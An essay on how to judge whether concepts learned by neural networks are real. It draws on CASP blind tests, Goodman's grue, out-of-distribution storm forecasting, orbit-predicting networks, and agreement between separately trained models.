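Measuring a protein's structure can take a laboratory months or years. CASP's organizers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they expect to publish soon, and release only the amino-acid sequences. In the latest round, CASP17, the organizers released sequences from late April to the end of July, and research groups had until the end of August to submit predicted structures (CASP, 2026). As the laboratories finished their measurements, independent assessors compared the predictions with the measured structures. Assessors can't compete in the part of the contest they judge, and competitors may not contact them directly.

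For single proteins, the usual score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and count how many amino acids are close to their measured positions. If $P_d$ is the percentage within *d* ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), then

$$\text{GDT\_TS}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}.$$

A prediction that puts 70% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 96% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 89. Groups also state how accurate they expect their predictions to be, so the assessors can check their calibration.

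In 2020 AlphaFold 2 lifted the median of the best scores above 90. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 2024 round, in which 110 groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets. For most single proteins, the best prediction agreed with the experiment about as well as measurement error allows. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, the groups did not miss any overall fold.

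Other targets were harder. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the protein complexes as very difficult, especially antibodies bound to their targets, and each group got only about a quarter of these right. Predictions for RNA were nearly always poor unless someone had already measured a related structure, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that networks have far fewer known RNA structures to learn from.

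CASP17's results came out at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several first places, including those for single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines side by side and chooses among their candidates. Coming first shows that a method beat its competitors, but not how close its predictions were to the measured structures, so the 2024 round is still the better guide to accuracy.

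### What blindness rules out

Networks can fit known answers, even random ones, but CASP competitors do not have the answers when they make their predictions. Sometimes the laboratories have not finished working them out either.

A blind test on new cases also prevents most leaks of test data into training. When researchers hold back part of a public collection for testing, near-copies of the held-back cases may remain in the training data. The researchers may also check their test score, change the network and check again, until the test has in effect become part of the training. Neither can happen with a structure that is not yet in any database. However, a database may already contain a close relative of the target. Using it is fair, but success is then weaker evidence that the network can predict proteins without known relatives. CASP17 therefore looked for proteins without known relatives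 in several of its categories.

Competitors also can't wait for the results and then choose the measure of success that makes them look best, because the assessors choose the measures. The assessors may add new measures after the predictions are in, but CASP limits this freedom by keeping them out of the competition they judge and, where possible, by also applying the previous round's criteria.

Blind predictions can also expose errors in the measurements used to check them. In 2024 an assessor compared predicted and measured structures with the raw microscope data and suggested improvements to three of the measured structures. A prediction fitted to a faulty measurement would have reproduced the error.

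Most networks are never given a blind test like CASP. Their makers rely on cross-validation, which repeats the usual test on held-out data, holding out a different part each time. Buckner accepts that cross-validation confirms that a feature helps prediction, but he thinks it is poorly suited to deciding whether the feature is a real aspect of the world. A blind test has the same limitation, since a network that relied on the museum's lamp would do just as well on new spectra from that museum.

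### Prediction and accommodation

People who build a hypothesis to fit a fact they already know are accommodating that fact. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether predicting a fact supports a hypothesis more than accommodating it does. William Whewell thought it does, and John Stuart Mill disagreed. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction imaginary. The argument for Mill and Keynes's side is that how well a fact supports a hypothesis should depend on what the fact and the hypothesis are, and neither changes with when someone learns the fact.

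The history of science offers examples for both sides. Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table accommodated about 60 known elements, but it became much more famous once chemists found gallium and scandium with roughly the properties he had predicted. But physicists also took Einstein's explanation of an oddity in Mercury's orbit as strong support for general relativity, although astronomers had known of the oddity for more than 50 years.

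In 1988 the philosopher Patrick Maher gave an example that helps explain the appeal of prediction. One person writes down the results of a series of coin tosses in advance and gets them all right. Another watches the tosses and writes down the results afterwards. Both then say the next toss will be heads. They have the same hypothesis and the same evidence, yet nearly everyone would trust the first person more.

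Suppose there were ten tosses, and we began with a 1% suspicion that this person had some way of knowing how the coin would land. Someone who was only guessing would get all ten right with a probability of 1 in 1,024. After ten correct predictions, the probability that the person has a method is therefore

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99/1024}\approx 0.91,$$

and the next call has about a 96% chance of being right. Anyone can write down ten results after seeing them, so our suspicion about the second person stays at 1%, and their next call has a 50.5% chance.

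So the correct predictions support the hypothesis indirectly, by giving us reason to trust the method that produced it. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober added in 2004 that people who adjust a hypothesis to known data are liable to fit the noise along with the pattern. Both explanations imply that it wouldn't matter when someone learned the facts if we could see exactly how they arrived at the hypothesis and knew they hadn't tailored it to the data. This would explain the Mercury case, since Einstein did not adjust his theory to produce the right orbit.

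This moderate position seems right, and it makes blind tests more important for machine concepts than for most human theories, because we can't easily see how a network arrived at a concept, and the network has more than enough weights to fit noise. Old data would be just as good a test if the network's makers had never used them, but with a blind test we don't have to trust the makers about that.

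### What 300 successes show

Suppose a laboratory draws 300 vorn samples at random from its store, and all of them dissolve. If a proportion *p* of the vorn samples in the store would fail to dissolve, the probability of seeing no failures is

$$(1-p)^{300}.$$

For *p* = 1%, this is 0.049, so the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* successes without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*, so lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 successes. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

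The 95% means that if the failure rate were 1% or more, at most about one test in 20 would find no failures. It is not the probability that the rate is below 1%, which also depends on how plausible the concept was before the test. The calculation assumes that the draws are independent. If the 300 samples were chips from ten rocks, they would provide little more information than ten independent samples.

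An average can also hide a rare type of case on which the concept always fails. If the concept failed on every vorn sample with carbonate sealed inside quartz, and one sample in 500 was of this type, there would be about a 55% chance that none of the 300 draws included one. The concept would then have a perfect score.

### When a network supplies a thousand concepts

The calculation changes if the laboratory tests many concepts and keeps the ones that do well. Suppose it uses each concept to predict which of 100 samples will dissolve, and half of them do. A worthless concept will be right about 50 times on average, but it has about a 4% chance of being right at least 59 times. Statisticians often set the pass mark so that a worthless concept has a 5% chance of passing. At that level, about 50 of every 1,000 worthless concepts will pass. Even if none of the 82,525 features that Kendiukhov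 found in Geneformer were any good, more than 4,000 would pass.

Blindness is no protection here, because the lucky concepts made honest predictions. The laboratory needs a second test on new samples. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 concepts are good and that a good concept passes 80% of the time:

| | Good concepts | Worthless concepts | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 20 | 980 | 2% |
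| After one test | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| After a second test | about 13 | 2 or 3 | 84% |

Most of the concepts that pass one test are worthless. The laboratory could instead divide the 5% threshold by the number of concepts and require a result that a worthless concept would achieve only once in 20,000 tries. This keeps the chance of any false pass below 5%, but many good concepts would fail unless the laboratory tested more samples.

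Delavari and colleagues repeatedly tested their guesses about male and female retinas in this way. At the 5% level, fewer than one of the 14 guesses should pass even the first round by chance, but nine did.

CASP's figures have a mild version of the same problem. The best score for each target is the highest among more than 100 groups, and nobody knew which group would be best until the predictions were scored. A biologist who has to choose one method in advance will do a little worse. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the best single group in 2024 was only slightly behind the combined best scores.

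### Emeralds drawn at random

A jeweller could have sealed the prediction "the next emerald will be grue" in an envelope every morning since 2020 and been right every time. Drawing 300 emeralds at random before *t* would support "grue" exactly as well as "green", with no failures for either and the same limit of 1%. No test that ends before *t* can separate the two. The 1% limit applies only to emeralds the jeweller could have drawn, so it doesn't cover an emerald that nobody examines until 2031.

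Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, reply that random sampling does count against grue-like predicates if the sample comes from the whole domain we want to know about. In their ideal case, every group of *n* things in the domain has the same chance of becoming the sample, and sampling doesn't change the things' intrinsic properties, which are those a thing has regardless of its relations to other things.

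They simulated a domain of 10,000 things, some of which had a property G, and drew random samples of 100. The share of G things in the sample was a good guide to the share in the domain. At worst, when half of the domain had the property, the two differed by just under 4 percentage points on average. They then defined a counterpart of grue:

- *x* is G\* = *x* is G and in the sample, or *x* is not G and not in the sample.

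If all 10,000 things are G, then all 100 things in the sample are G\*, but none of the other 9,900 are. Someone who generalized from the sample would expect 100% of the domain to be G\*, but only 1% is. (The error disappears if exactly half of the things are G, but nobody can count on that.) G\* fails because, unlike G, it applies to different things when a different sample is chosen.

The argument does not require G things to resemble one another. Thorn and Schurz point out that someone could have picked them to be as varied as possible, provided the choice was independent of the sample. This is the most permissive answer to Goodman considered so far, and it greatly strengthens the case for trusting machine concepts. If a network fixes which of 100,000 stored samples are vorn and the laboratory then tests a random 300 of the vorn ones, the laboratory can generalize to the remaining vorn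 samples in the store, whether or not they have anything else in common.

A grue speaker might object that grue is the intrinsic property and that green depends on what we sample. Thorn and Schurz answer that whether a property is intrinsic is a question of fact, so either the grue speaker or the green speaker is mistaken, and that common sense and science favour green. They admit this would not persuade a sceptic, but it is enough for researchers who already accept ordinary mineralogy.

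The bigger practical limitation is that nobody can draw a random sample from a domain that includes emeralds still underground or patients not yet born. The 300 tests support a conclusion about the store, but not about samples that arrive next year from a different mine.

Even within the domain, Thorn and Schurz leave some cases undecided. They discuss a device that turns each whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 into a 0 or a 1. The results for 1,000 randomly chosen numbers all fit a function *f*, but they also fit a function *f*\* that agrees with *f* on those numbers and disagrees on all the rest. On their account, neither function is projectible unless we have background reasons to prefer one. This seems too cautious if someone wrote down *f* before the draw. Nobody could have written down *f*\* in advance without extraordinary luck, because it depends on which numbers were drawn. The limit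 of 3/*n* applies to a hypothesis chosen beforehand, so committing to predictions in advance can give us a reason to prefer one hypothesis when random sampling alone does not.

Natural properties still matter when samples are small. If half of the things have a property, the average error with four draws instead of 100 would be about 19 percentage points. Thorn and Schurz ran further simulations in which things had four measurable qualities and formed clusters, like natural kinds. Predicates that matched the clusters were more reliable for small samples than predicates that cut across them. A doctor who has seen four patients with a rare disease therefore can't ignore whether "vorn" picks out a natural kind, though a laboratory with thousands of samples can.

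### Hurricanes stronger than any in the training data

Random sampling gives no guarantee about cases outside the population sampled. To test a network on such cases, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest tropical storms from its training data, then used it to forecast storms of that kind (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*).

The network, FourCastNet, learns from ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather. The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. For the main experiment, they removed every moment between 1979 and 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded roughly all storms of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data, so for comparison they trained other networks on data that kept all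 the strong storms but lacked a random quarter. Two more training sets lacked strong storms in just one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They trained five networks on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest category.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
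| Random quarter removed | About the same |
| Strong tropical storms removed everywhere | Far too weak |
| Strong storms removed in one basin | Strong in that basin too, but less accurate than with complete data |

Hurricane Lee, in 2023, is a typical example. Its winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. The researchers made 255 forecasts of it with each version, combining five networks with 51 slightly different starting conditions. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on strong storms predicted that Lee would reach Category 5. The networks trained without strong storms predicted that it would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hectopascals for all five days. Someone relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a moderate hurricane.

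The ordinary scores would not have revealed the fault. The networks trained without strong storms did as well as the others on everyday global weather, weaker tropical storms and storm paths. The test was not blind, since the researchers knew how the storms had turned out, but none of the networks had trained on those storms. A blind test on random days would also have missed the fault, because Category 5 storms are so rare.

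The networks' training data included pressures below 988 hectopascals outside the tropics, but this did not help with tropical storms. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy differently, from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their winds are less closely related to their pressure. Training on tropical storms in another ocean did help. For three of 13 storms in the western Pacific, networks trained without any strong storms from that region did about as well as those trained on complete data. This is roughly what the natural-kinds view predicts, since storms in the two oceans share a mechanism.

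Even the networks with complete data had not learned all of that mechanism. In a real hurricane, the wind speed above the lowest layer of air balances the difference in pressure. In the forecasts, the two were out of balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the storm's strength was about right.

Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other AI weather models because they learn in much the same way. Smart Cities Dive (2026) quotes Hassanzadeh's more recent warning that these models, which typically learn from only about 40 years of weather, struggle with events they have never seen. The team is working on ways to combine AI models with physics-based ones.

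Newer models look better on real storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use improved on a leading physics-based system, by a larger margin near cyclones than globally. This is good evidence that they can be relied on for storms like those on record, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result, because their training data included strong storms. The models' intensity forecasts also stayed close to the range in ERA5, even after further training on a different set of weather analyses.

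### Planets without gravity

A network can also fail when someone asks it a new question about familiar cases. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position. In solar systems it had not seen, it scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

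Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance *r* between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had made a similar step by training it a little further on each of 100 artificial tasks and watching how it generalized. If it already represented masses, positions and velocities, it should need only a few examples to learn anything that depends simply on them. The network often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in nearly the same state.

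They then trained it to predict the force and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five collections of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three did not include distance. When the researchers gave another learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

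The network's concepts were therefore excellent for one induction but useless for another that physicists consider closely related. A blind test on a million more orbits would not have revealed this, because it would have tested only the task the network was trained on.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from this network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had only partly done so. Without an accurate map of space, it couldn't calculate the distances it needed to calculate gravity.

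Their own networks received positions as ordinary numbers, with some noise added in training to stop small errors from building up. These networks learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get something like Newton's law, the researchers also had to limit how much of the past a network could see. For a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give

$$r_{\text{next}} \approx 2r_{\text{now}} - r_{\text{previous}} + a\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

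where each *r* is now the planet's position relative to the sun and *a* is its acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can fit a curve and continue it. One that sees only the last few positions can't do this as easily, and has to work out something equivalent to *a*. Liu and colleagues report that their networks with a short view did form representations of the force.

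This is a good reply to the claim that such networks can never find physical laws. It is less reassuring for unfamiliar concepts. The task was simpler, with one planet at a time and the same strength of gravity throughout, and the researchers knew which law they hoped to find. Physicists often assume that the immediate future depends only on the present state, so limiting how much of the past the network could use had some justification. But if nobody had known Newton's law, good predictions of orbits would not have shown which of the two networks had come closer to it.

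### Testing where rivals disagree

In both experiments, researchers learned more from one well-chosen kind of case than they could have from any number of typical ones. This suggests designing tests by stating the rival concepts that agree on all past data, finding cases where their predictions differ, writing the predictions down, and then testing those cases.

For the orbits, two rivals are a network that continues the ellipse it has fitted and a network that calculates the force. They make the same predictions for every undisturbed planet. Suppose a sudden push makes a planet on a circular orbit 10% faster. By Newton's laws, it will swing out to about 1.5 times its original distance and take about 42% longer to go round. A network that continues the old curve will predict that the planet stays on the circle, at least until it has been given enough of the new path to fit. Testing the networks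 on this planet can therefore tell them apart, which testing them on a thousand more undisturbed orbits could not do.

Machines can also choose such tests. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robotic system that investigated yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, selected experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the probabilities of the hypotheses.

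The same approach could break the tie between two networks that group mineral samples differently. Suppose their predictions differ for 2% of the samples in the store. A random test of 300 samples would include only about six disputed ones. The laboratory could instead run both networks on the whole store, which takes very little computing, and put 60 of the disputed samples in acid. Exactly one network is right about each. If the first is right about 45 and the second about 15, the laboratory has strong evidence that the first is better, although their overall accuracy differs by only about one percentage point.

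The laboratory picked these 60 samples because they were hard to agree on, so they don't show how often either network will be wrong in ordinary use. The laboratory still needs a random sample to estimate that.

Choosing cases this way also depends on having the right rival hypotheses. Nobody had one for how KataGo judges ringed groups, and it took an automated search to expose the weakness. Such a search needs an easy way to check each answer, which is available in Go but usually not in medicine.

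## Does agreement between separately trained systems show that a concept is real?

When nobody can check a network's answer directly, a laboratory can still check whether other networks give the same answer. Suppose five teams have each trained a network on mineral spectra, and all five networks contain a feature that picks out the vorn samples. Buckner suggests using such agreement as evidence, a strategy sociologists call triangulation. They don't fully trust any single kind of survey or interview, so they ask the same question by as many different methods as they can. An answer that several methods produce is less likely to be an artefact of one method.

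In a famous example from physics, Jean Perrin compared more than a dozen ways of working out how many molecules a standard amount of a substance contains. His comparison, made around 1910, included methods based on the jiggling of grains in water, radioactive decay and the blue of the sky, and they gave similar results. This agreement helped persuade the remaining sceptics that atoms exist, because a fault in the microscope work on the grains could not have affected the measurements of radioactivity.

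### The independence calculation

Suppose each of the five networks has a 20% chance of producing a certain artefact. If these chances are independent, all five networks produce it with a probability of

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032,$$

or about 3 in 10,000. But if a shared cause, such as the museum's lamp, produces the artefact in all of them or in none, the chance stays at 20%.

Suppose we begin with even odds that the vorn pattern is real, and that a real pattern would turn up in every network. Finding it in one network raises the probability that it is real to 1/1.2, or 83%. Finding it in all five raises this to 99.97% if the networks are independent, but leaves it at 83% if they share whatever would cause the artefact. Even a 2% chance that something would produce the artefact in every network keeps our confidence from rising above about 98%, however many more networks of the same kind we train.

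Separately trained networks usually have much in common. They may share training data, an architecture and an objective. Teams that collect their own samples may still use the same model of spectrometer. Most networks also favour simple functions, which could lead them all to the same shortcut. Every network that exists today finished training before *t*, so five networks that track grue would agree with each other as closely as five that track green.

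### Shared mistakes

Language models from different companies can be far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models with the same maker or architecture agreed more often on their mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed.

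Some of this agreement may be harmless. A question can have one especially tempting wrong answer, or the answer key can be mistaken, in which case the models that agree may be right.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* forecasters make errors of similar size with a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

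$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. The three models are therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.77, or 1.3. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the human range comes from earlier research on other questions. But the gap is large.

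Separately trained systems can all agree and still be wrong. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them. If the models had equal error rates and erred independently, each would have to be wrong nearly half the time to produce that many shared mistakes.

### Attacks that work on many networks

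Buckner describes researchers' surprise when adversarial examples made to fool one network also fooled others, often into giving the same wrong label. This is hard to explain by random quirks. Ilyas and colleagues argue that separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features, so an alteration that exploits those features in one network works on others too.

The transfer of these attacks is good evidence that networks find common patterns that people miss. However, we would equally expect the attacks to transfer if the networks shared a flaw. If they all learned the same shortcut from similar photographs, one attack on that shortcut would fool them all.

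Li and colleagues tested which differences between networks affect whether an attack on one transfers to another. Attacks on an ordinary classifier transferred well to classifiers with other architectures, but poorly to a network with the same architecture that had been trained to match altered copies of the same photograph. A test that varied only the architecture would have found strong agreement and missed that it depends on the training objective.

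Some of the shared features may be connected to things people can see. Springer and colleagues found that attacks transfer better when designed against a robust network, which relies more on recognizable patterns. Buckner also mentions experiments with people. In one, altered images fooled people who saw them only briefly. In another, people guessed better than chance which labels computers would give to images that looked like nonsense. A human brain differs from a network far more than two networks usually differ from each other, so agreement between people and networks is a stronger check. But it can only support features that people respond to, which may exclude those in M − H.

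### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and captions are like those shadows, and networks trained on either might come to represent the things that cast them.

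To compare a vision network with a language network, the researchers used photographs paired with captions. For each photograph *i*, they found the *k* other photographs nearest to it in the vision network's activation space, $N_k^{\text{img}}(i)$. They did the same for its caption in the language network, which gives $N_k^{\text{text}}(i)$. The similarity score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

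$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\big|N_k^{\text{img}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\big|}{k}.$$

Language models that predicted text better also matched vision networks better. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. But the agreement score between language and vision reached only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, that is an average of fewer than two matching neighbours out of ten, while unrelated networks would average 0.1 matching neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

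Language models trained only on text arrange colours roughly as people perceive them, and so does a method based on which colours occur together in photographs. This is modest evidence that our colour concepts reflect more than a habit of speech, though people produced both the text and the photographs.

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions. They acknowledge other causes, such as researchers' preference for human-like systems and for designs that suit the available hardware. Their mathematical argument assumes that each kind of observation preserves all the information about the underlying events, which a caption does not. They also accept that specialized systems may succeed through shortcuts and never converge. A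 network trained only to predict which minerals dissolve would be such a system.

### What survives better measurement

Similarity scores can rise for reasons unrelated to what networks have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such reasons. First, some measures give higher scores to networks whose layers output more numbers, even if the networks are unrelated. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best match. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, that gives 768 chances of a high score.

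Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling which caption went with which photograph, recalculating the scores each time, and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. The apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the data largely disappeared, but networks still agreed on which items were neighbours.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that this agreement is coarse. With 1,024 pairs, the nearest available neighbour may not be very similar, so two networks can pick the same one for lack of alternatives. When the researchers searched among 15 million pairs, the score between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test, so some fall was to be expected, but two networks that both process images, or both process text,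 still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collection. A vision network and a language model can both group things sensibly but by different concepts. Given a car, the vision network might find other cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions that name the same model of car.

Longer captions helped only up to a length of between 100 and 250 words. Better language models tended to match vision more closely, but this trend also levelled off among recent models when the researchers judged them by reasoning and knowledge tests.

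Vision and language networks agree best on broad categories, for which people already have words. Networks agree closely on fine distinctions mainly when they process the same kind of input, which is also when they are least independent. Both patterns make it harder to use agreement between networks as evidence for unfamiliar concepts.

Researchers still debate how to measure agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, even after correction, agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the larger pattern of relations among items, but weakens as the test requires distances to match more exactly. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the neighbour score places no constraint on distances. A concept like "vorn" is a direction with a cut-off, so two networks could agree about every sample's neighbours and still draw its boundary in different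 places.

Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't establish what their shared feature represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies to networks a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about the mind. If dogs usually cause a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too, something must explain why the state represents dogs and not "dogs or horses in poor light". Similarity scores can't explain this, because they compare networks with one another. If carbonate and the lamp's faint line occur together in all the spectra, five identical features could be tracking either. The paper suggests studying what a state does inside the network, but even that may not distinguish two causes that have always occurred together.

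### Scientific models and games

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Models that receive molecules as strings of letters partly agreed with models that receive the positions of atoms in space. Among materials models, those that predicted energies more accurately were more similar to the best one. This suggests the models are learning something common about matter.

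Other results from the same study show why agreement alone is not enough to establish that a concept is real. On familiar kinds of material, models with the same training data were more alike than models with the same architecture. On large molecules unlike those in their training data, similarity depended more on architecture, and nearly all the models did badly while representing almost the same incomplete information. A researcher who measured only overall agreement could have mistaken this shared failure for evidence of a real concept.

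Most of the materials models also learned from energies that researchers had calculated with an approximation called PBE, which tends to slightly overestimate the size of crystals. If the models agree on the larger size, it is because they learned the same error from PBE, so their agreement is not evidence that crystals are that large.

These comparisons cover whole representations, so they don't show that any particular unfamiliar concept recurs. Work on games has looked at particular concepts, but mostly human ones. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) probed two differently built Go networks for terms from players' comments. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) repeated its main results on the board game Hex across several architectures, also using human-defined concepts. The student networks that learned AlphaZero's new chess concepts were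 earlier versions of AlphaZero, so they are not independent evidence. Looking for the same concepts in Stockfish, a chess program with a very different design, would be a better test, although its developers have trained it partly on data from a program modelled on AlphaZero.

The clearest example of a concept that machines shared and people lacked may be a mistaken one. The ring attack that beat KataGo also beat other superhuman Go programs, though much less often, and the transformer version of KataGo had the same weakness. These programs all learned by self-play, so their agreement that certain ringed groups were safe was poor evidence that the groups were safe.

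### Knowing what to vary

To make agreement informative, researchers have to vary the likely causes of an artefact. Suppose the laboratory uses two mineral collections, two spectrometers, two architectures and two training objectives, and trains a network on each of the 16 combinations. It can give all the networks the same samples and check which ones have a feature that picks out the vorn samples. If only the eight networks trained on the museum's collection have it, something about that collection is probably responsible. If all 16 have it, none of the four choices explains it, at least for the versions tried.

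Buckner points out that this plan is difficult because we often don't know which design choices to vary. Networks also differ in their number of layers, activation functions and much else. Testing every combination of 20 choices, with two options for each, would take more than a million networks. Buckner therefore argues that triangulation needs a theory of which design choices cause which artefacts.

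Researchers have such a theory for one simple case. Early image-generating networks often left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced these to the size of the steps in which a network built up the image, and found a method that reduced them. A dozen networks with the same fault would have agreed on the checkerboard, even though it came from their design. Once researchers knew the cause, they could test for it with a single comparison. They don't yet have a comparable theory for most features inside scientific networks.

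If networks that differed in every way known to matter still agreed on "vorn", that would be strong evidence that the concept is not an artefact, but not strong evidence against grue-like rivals.

### How the five views can use agreement

Agreement between networks doesn't entrench a concept in Goodman's sense, because networks that share a feature have not overtly adopted a hypothesis. But "feature shared by independently built networks" could serve as a parent predicate. If people had successfully relied on many such features, "vorn" could inherit some entrenchment from that predicate.

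On the natural-kinds view, agreement matters most when the methods detect different properties. If one network groups samples by their spectra, another groups them by how they scatter X-rays, and the two groupings match, a common mechanism is a good explanation. Agreement from ten more networks that use spectra would add much less evidence.

Someone who relies on simplicity can use agreement to depend less on the choice of language. If networks with different biases all find "vorn", it is probably simple in several languages. An experimenter would use agreement to choose which features to test first, then change the suspected shared cause, such as the lamp.

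A reliabilist would treat agreement among all five networks as a type of process with its own success rate. If 97% of the unanimous predictions prove correct, compared with 90% of the best network's predictions overall, the laboratory has a reason to trust unanimity on similar samples. It has to measure these rates with acid tests rather than a sixth network. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them.
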